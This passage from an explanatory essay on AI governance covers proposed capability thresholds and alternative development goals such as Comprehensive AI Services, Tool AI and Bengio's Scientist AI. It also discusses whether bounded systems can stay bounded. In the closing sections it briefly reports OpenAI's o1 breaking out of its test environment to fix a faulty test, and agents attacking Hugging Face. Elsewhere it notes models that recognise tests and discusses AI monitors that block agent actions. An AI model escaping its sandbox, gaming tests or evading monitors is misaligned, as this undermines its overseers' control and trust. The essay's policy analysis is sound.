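Halving the speed would still matter a great deal to anyone who thinks safety research needs time, but it would not be the firm limit that Altman and Brockman describe.

Mowshowitz notes that scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on how each company divides up text and what it trains on. OpenAI's test set comes from its own private code. A shared limit would need a shared test, on text that no developer had trained on or could later obtain. Even then, a score would not show which abilities a model has. Yudkowsky observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so a limit of 0.70 might be reached well before a dangerous ability appears or just after.

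OpenAI has not proposed a first limit or a starting date. Constantin adds that OpenAI has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman hopes to build on a White House accord that six AI companies signed in September, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The condition for passing a limit may be the hardest part to settle. Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies can measure perplexity precisely, but there is no comparable measure of how well they understand their models.

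### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei proposed a different combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that requires leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have independent evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run that looked too dangerous. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

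The waiting period is an unusual threshold because it targets one use of a model, in AI research, at the point where a feedback loop would begin. It would apply even if the company never released the model. Days are easy to count, but someone would still have to define "much stronger", and companies might respond by releasing many small improvements, none of which qualified on its own. A wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than METR's 3.6-month doubling time for the time horizon, so it would give evaluators time to work without slowing progress very much.

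David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He has a point, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new ones can. A revenue threshold would spare small companies that burden, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with no sales. The charge applies less well to the power to block training, which would affect the companies closest to the frontier first.

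Unlike OpenAI, Amodei gives outsiders a clear role in enforcement. His plan relies more on the judgement of evaluators and officials than on any single number, which makes it harder to game but also easier to dispute in court. It could use several of the quantities in the table below, using compute or perplexity to prompt a closer look and tests of dangerous capabilities to inform the decision.

| Quantity | Observable in advance? | What it misses | Example |
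|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Partly, from design and early tests | Narrow systems that do harm | EU definition of a general-purpose AI model |
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Efficient designs, copied abilities, better software after training | $10^{25}$ FLOP in the EU, $10^{26}$ in California |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Well-funded companies that sell little | $500 million in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
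| Dangerous capabilities | Partly, if tests bring them out | Abilities nobody tested for, and models that recognise tests | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity |
| Use and sector | Yes, if the provider states a purpose | Improvised uses, and harm during development | Recruitment software in Annex III of the AI Act |
| Severity of harm | No, only as a forecast | Near misses and harm spread over many incidents | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in SB 53 |
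| Perplexity | Yes, during pretraining | Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools | OpenAI's proposed common limits |
| Superhuman general ability | No accepted test | Dangerous systems that fall short of it | Statement on Superintelligence |

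## Other goals proposed for AI development

Laws can limit what developers build without giving them a better goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of AGI, while other critics have proposed particular replacements. These replacements differ mainly in what developers would have to give up.

| Goal | What developers would build | What they would give up |
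|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Many services, each with a bounded task | The need for any single general system |
| Tool AI, as Anthony Aguirre defines it | Systems with at most two of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | The combination of all three |
| Scientist AI | A general predictor without goals | Autonomy |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Specialists that learn new tasks quickly | Generality within one system |
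| Humanist superintelligence | Expert systems for fields such as medicine | On paper, some of both; in practice, little beyond the old purpose |
| AI that complements workers | Tools that let people do more | Neither; only the purpose changes |

If a university hospital wanted a new antibiotic for a drug-resistant infection, a system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter could do nearly all the work. Staff would give it the aim and a budget. Over the following months, it would read the literature, design molecules, order samples, learn from failed tests and draft the application for a clinical trial. Staff would have only one system to instruct, but they would struggle to follow everything it did.

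### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people who worried about superintelligence were picturing the wrong kind of machine. He said they usually modelled it on an idealised human decision maker who pursues a single set of aims. Drexler started instead from how companies develop and use AI. Because they build systems to perform tasks, he expected general ability to come from a growing collection of services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services.

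A service delivers a bounded result, using limited time and resources. Translating a book is a service, even if it takes deep knowledge of history and engineering, because the job ends when the translation is finished. Making a company as rich as possible is not a service, because that job never ends. Separate services could propose AI designs, train models and test them. AI research could then speed up without any single system rewriting itself. Customers could still buy agents, but progress in AI would not depend on those agents.

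Under one proposal, a hospital would get separate services for searching the literature, designing molecules, predicting toxicity and planning a drug trial. Its staff could test the toxicity service on drugs whose effects they already knew, and they would have no reason to let it order chemicals. Limiting each service to one task answers the criticism that nobody can properly test a system meant for every task.

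Part of Drexler's picture is outdated. Developers now usually train one large general model and adapt it to different tasks, whereas many readers took him to expect a separately trained model for each task. The hospital's four services might be four sets of instructions to the same model. The limits would then be in the software around the model, and whoever runs it could remove them.

Hospital staff might also tire of passing results between services and add one to coordinate the rest. If they told the coordinator to keep going until it had an antibiotic, the services would together form an agent, much like the "patchwork AGI" of Tomašev and colleagues. Drexler's design would still have an advantage as long as staff kept reading the messages that pass between services, because these are easier to interpret than what happens inside a model.

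Companies sell something like Drexler's catalogue. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 2026) announced separate models for coding, cybersecurity and images, among others. Some of these are agents, which Drexler's model allows as long as their tasks have limits.

### Avoiding one combination

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls for blocking the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other things instead. The essay's website defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre thinks developers must not build systems that combine all three until they can guarantee that the systems are secure. He would enforce this partly through limits on computing power and strict legal liability.

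Developers could still build many kinds of systems under Aguirre's proposal. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent at one task and does not act by itself. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A hospital could have a superb system that only designs molecules, or a general assistant that reads papers and waits for instructions. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI, and his proposal reflects the point that generality is more dangerous in a system that also acts on its own.

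"High" is vague for each property, so a regulator would have three unclear borders instead of one. A worse problem is that autonomy costs much less to add than the other two. Making a model more general or more intelligent usually takes an expensive training run, but a programmer can make a capable general model more autonomous by connecting it to some tools and running it in a loop. A short program could therefore give the hospital's obedient assistant the forbidden combination. Aguirre's line is much firmer around narrow systems, since nobody can quickly turn a self-driving car into a general assistant.

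Aguirre mostly proposes rules, so there is no flagship product to judge. Contrary to his proposals, the leading companies now sell general models that work as agents for long periods.

### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed giving up only autonomy. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to influence events. People could use it to speed up research, check what AI agents were about to do, and help build more capable AI more safely. The proposal responds to the worry that a capable system may have bad goals by giving the system no goals of its own.

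At its centre is a Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence. An Explainer suggests possible explanations for the evidence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes the rule that should hold between the Predictor's answers:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Here $X$ is the statement and each $z$ is a possible explanation, exactly one of which is true. $P(X \mid z)$ is the probability of the statement if $z$ is true.

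Hospital staff might ask whether a new compound will damage the liver. Suppose the Predictor gives a 30 percent chance that the body turns the compound into a harmful by-product, and a 40 percent risk of damage if that happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk should then be $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.05$, or 15.5 percent. If the Predictor answered "5 percent" when asked directly, staff could get a different answer by splitting the question into these steps. Its training penalises such inconsistencies, although a consistent set of probabilities can still be wrong.

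Two other features are meant to keep the Predictor honest. Developers would label its training material so that it learned to distinguish what people wrote from what is true. They would also never reward a prediction for its effects, because a forecast can make itself come true. If the Predictor called a compound useless, the hospital might never test it, and nobody would find out if the forecast was wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking counterfactual questions, such as what a test would show if nobody had seen the prediction.

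A Predictor could also supervise agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the flaw, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and separate software would compare these estimates with set limits before allowing the installation. The limits would have to be very strict for an agent that acts often. If the limit were a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious harm per action, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day at that limit would cause serious harm about once every ten days.

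LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, has tried to prove that training would produce a safe Predictor. It presented the argument publicly in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), proves an upper limit on the chance that training selects a dangerous predictor. The limit is reassuring only if dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the training data about equally well. The paper gives reasons to expect this but does not establish it for specific threats. It covers only misalignment in the Predictor itself and leaves safety cases for agents built on it to future work.

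The best objection is that somebody has to act on the predictions. The hospital's staff could ask which experiment was most likely to lead to an antibiotic, run it and ask again. If they wrote a program to ask the questions and place the orders, they would have an agent with an honest Predictor inside it. Such an agent might well be safer than today's agents, because its aims would not distort its forecasts, but a proof about the Predictor would not show that the whole system was safe.

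In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for Scientist AI. Soltys (2026) reports that LawZero will use the money for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada.

### Specialists that learn quickly

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) object more to the word "general" than to autonomy. They argue that a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and measurable. They fault OpenAI's charter because a test of "most economically valuable work" would need an ever-growing list of tasks. They think Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general.

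Their proposed replacement for AGI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect the best route to be self-supervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data, together with world models, which predict how an environment will change and let a system plan.

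The case for specialising rests on limited resources. The "No Free Lunch" theorem implies that no learning method is best for every problem, and training a model on one task can make it worse at another. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system which also had to fold laundry would predict protein shapes as well, unless it developed specialised parts. They accept that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They think engineers will need to know less and less about proteins, but will still get better results by training the system on proteins alone.

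Under this goal, the hospital would get an AI specialized in molecules that adapted to the resistant bacterium from a few hundred laboratory results, and perhaps a separate AI to plan the trial. Staff would judge the first AI by how many results it needed before its predictions became useful, which is a more practical measure than whether it had reached human level.

Microsoft's prices give the argument some support. Microsoft AI reports that its MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task, and that MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40 percent of the price. A buyer who needs only one kind of work done may have little reason to pay for a general-purpose system.

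The theorem supports less than it seems to because, like LeCun's count of visual tasks, it includes problems with no pattern. Real tasks have a lot in common. A model that has learned chemistry can learn about toxicity more easily, which helps to explain why general models have done so well and why many good specialist models are built from general ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise language models that produce text one piece at a time. They argue that small errors compound over many steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, a model would get through 10,000 steps correctly less than once in 20,000 tries. This calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Current agents run tests, notice failures and try again, and they complete work that they would almost certainly fail at if they couldn't correct their errors.

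The larger difficulty is that the new goal is about as ambitious as the old one. A system that could learn to beat people at any human task would be broader than the charter requires. Much of the limit on the goal comes from the word "useful", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to define. They also say little about safety. If a hospital tested a specialist system in January and it had learned new skills by June, the January results might no longer apply.

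AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded, is building world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, opposes using the term "AGI" and says the company does not chase labels, according to 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026).

### Superintelligence with a humanist purpose

Microsoft came late to this debate because of its contract with OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that the contract had barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train. In November 2025, once it was free to do so, the company formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

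Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, rejects a race to AGI. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He instead wants AI that works on particular human problems, tends to specialise in one domain and has limits on its autonomy. The focus on particular problems answers the complaint that AGI is a measure of ability with no stated purpose. He also argues that several specialised superintelligences would be easier to contain than one that was better than people at everything.

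Medicine is Suleyman's main example. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes a Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, that correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Experienced physicians correctly diagnosed about 20 percent, but they had to work without the colleagues and textbooks that most doctors would consult on a difficult case.

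MAI-DxO is less specialised than it sounds, because it directs a general-purpose model through medical diagnosis and so still relies on the breadth that Suleyman wants to avoid. *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Microsoft tested the system with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes how the company has since taken the medical part of the plan further by developing a health model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Mayo will own the model and use it in its hospitals before other organisations get access. Mayo argues that healthcare needs a purpose-built model because the work requires clinical context, records of patients over time, and testing in real use. The model is a clear example of a powerful system with a defined setting and an owner who can monitor its use.

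The rest of the company's work looks much like other AI developers'. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reports that Microsoft had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Suleyman told staff that it was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 and had used a quarter of the computing power. In November, Microsoft AI advertised prices that let customers "run agents 24-7". Suleyman's essay also promises an AI companion with a broad role, helping everyone learn, work and feel supported.

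None of this proves bad faith. A general base model can be the cheapest way to make a medical one, and an agent can run all day within limits. But outsiders would need to see those limits to know how far Microsoft's goal differs from AGI. In September 2026 the company opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). If the code states what the models may not do without human involvement, it could make the "humanist" label partly testable.

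### AI that complements workers

Some economists want developers to judge success differently. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued that the field puts too much effort into imitating people. Machines that copy what workers do can replace them, which weakens workers' bargaining power and concentrates wealth and influence among the machines' owners. People become more valuable when machines instead do what people can't.

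He asks readers to imagine that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. People would have had pottery and sheep without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from new things that people learned to make, and a goal of matching existing human work leaves these out.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made a related case in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They argue that people can choose the direction technology takes, and that current incentives push it towards automation. US tax law, for instance, generally taxes wages more heavily than equipment and software, so a firm may replace a worker even when the machine is barely better. They propose making these taxes more equal and giving workers more say over how employers use AI.

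In the antibiotic programme, software might help a technician interpret unusual results that previously only a senior chemist could handle. There is evidence from customer support that this kind of help works. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by roughly 15 percent, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

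However, the same software can often either complement people or replace them. If every technician becomes 15 percent more productive, the hospital can run more experiments or employ fewer technicians. The hospital's budget will influence that choice more than the software's design will. Complementarity may also be temporary, as it seems to have been in chess.

This makes the goal more convincing as economic policy than as an instruction to engineers. Suleyman has adopted its language, promising AI that helps "support and grow human roles". A good test of such a promise would be whether the company making it publishes what happens to jobs and wages where customers use its products.

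### Whether useful systems can stay bounded

The proposals by Drexler, Aguirre, Bengio and Suleyman all depend on useful systems staying within limits. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers to remove those limits. The essay responds partly to Holden Karnofsky, who distinguished a tool, which works out the best action and displays it, from an agent, which carries that action out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought developers could choose the tool version of almost any program, but that also means they can easily switch to the agent version.

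Branwen's economic argument is that people become the slowest part of the process. Suppose each cycle of the antibiotic programme takes nine days of laboratory work and one day for a scientist to approve the next experiment. Dropping the approval would shorten the cycle by only a tenth. If robots cut the laboratory work to one day, dropping the approval would halve it. As the machines improve, keeping a person in charge therefore slows the hospital's work by a larger proportion. The person may also become less useful, because people who nearly always accept a system's advice stop checking it carefully.

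Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to find out. Suppose the hospital wants the lowest effective dose among 1,000 possibilities, and every higher dose also works. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining doses with each test, and finish in about ten tests. With a plan fixed in advance, the hospital would have to test nearly every dose to be sure of the answer. Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as any tool.

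The argument about learning is weaker than it looks. The gain comes from choosing the tests, and a tool can recommend each one for a person to run. The hospital would need ten approvals, which is little extra work in a programme that takes years. An agent also matches a tool only if it has learned when not to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not learned this, and a hospital can't let a system learn it by making mistakes on patients.

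Another reply is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict existing data, which needs no agency. Pachocki's argument for perplexity supports this, but Ivanov's results suggest that techniques applied after pretraining also matter a lot. Some of these techniques teach models to reason before answering rather than to act, so it is unclear how much agency itself contributes.

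A bleaker view is that developers may get agents without choosing to build them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to succeed at hard problems makes it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The argument is a problem for anyone who trains a model to finish long tasks and hopes to sell it as a tool. It applies less to Scientist AI, whose designers would avoid rewarding outcomes.

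The products companies sold in 2026 mostly fit Branwen's economic argument. Coding and cybersecurity agents became central products, and even a company committed to limits on autonomy advertised agents that never stop. But the pressure toward autonomy is uneven. Spreadsheets don't need goals of their own, and companies still sell software that transcribes speech or reads mammograms, returns a result and stops. In medicine, the law often requires a person to approve the decision, and removing a scientist's approval would hardly shorten the human trials that make drug research slow. In cybersecurity, however, an attack can succeed in minutes, so a defender who waits for approval may lose.

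Bounded systems therefore seem likely to remain in use where delays do little harm, mistakes have serious consequences or the law requires human involvement. They are least likely to remain in use in software, cybersecurity and AI research, where an uncontrolled agent could also do the most damage. A proposal that depends on every company in these fields choosing a tool rather than an agent is unlikely to work without enforcement.

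LawZero also has a plan in case companies keep building agents. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes Scientist AI as a system to monitor, judge and block the models that companies already run. Companies could keep selling agents, but the agents' owners would have to install this supervisor, wait for its judgment and accept it when it blocks an action. Each check takes time, so competition could push companies to weaken the supervisor, just as it pushes them to remove human oversight. That pressure would be much lower for a Predictor that can judge an action in a second than for a scientist who needs a day.
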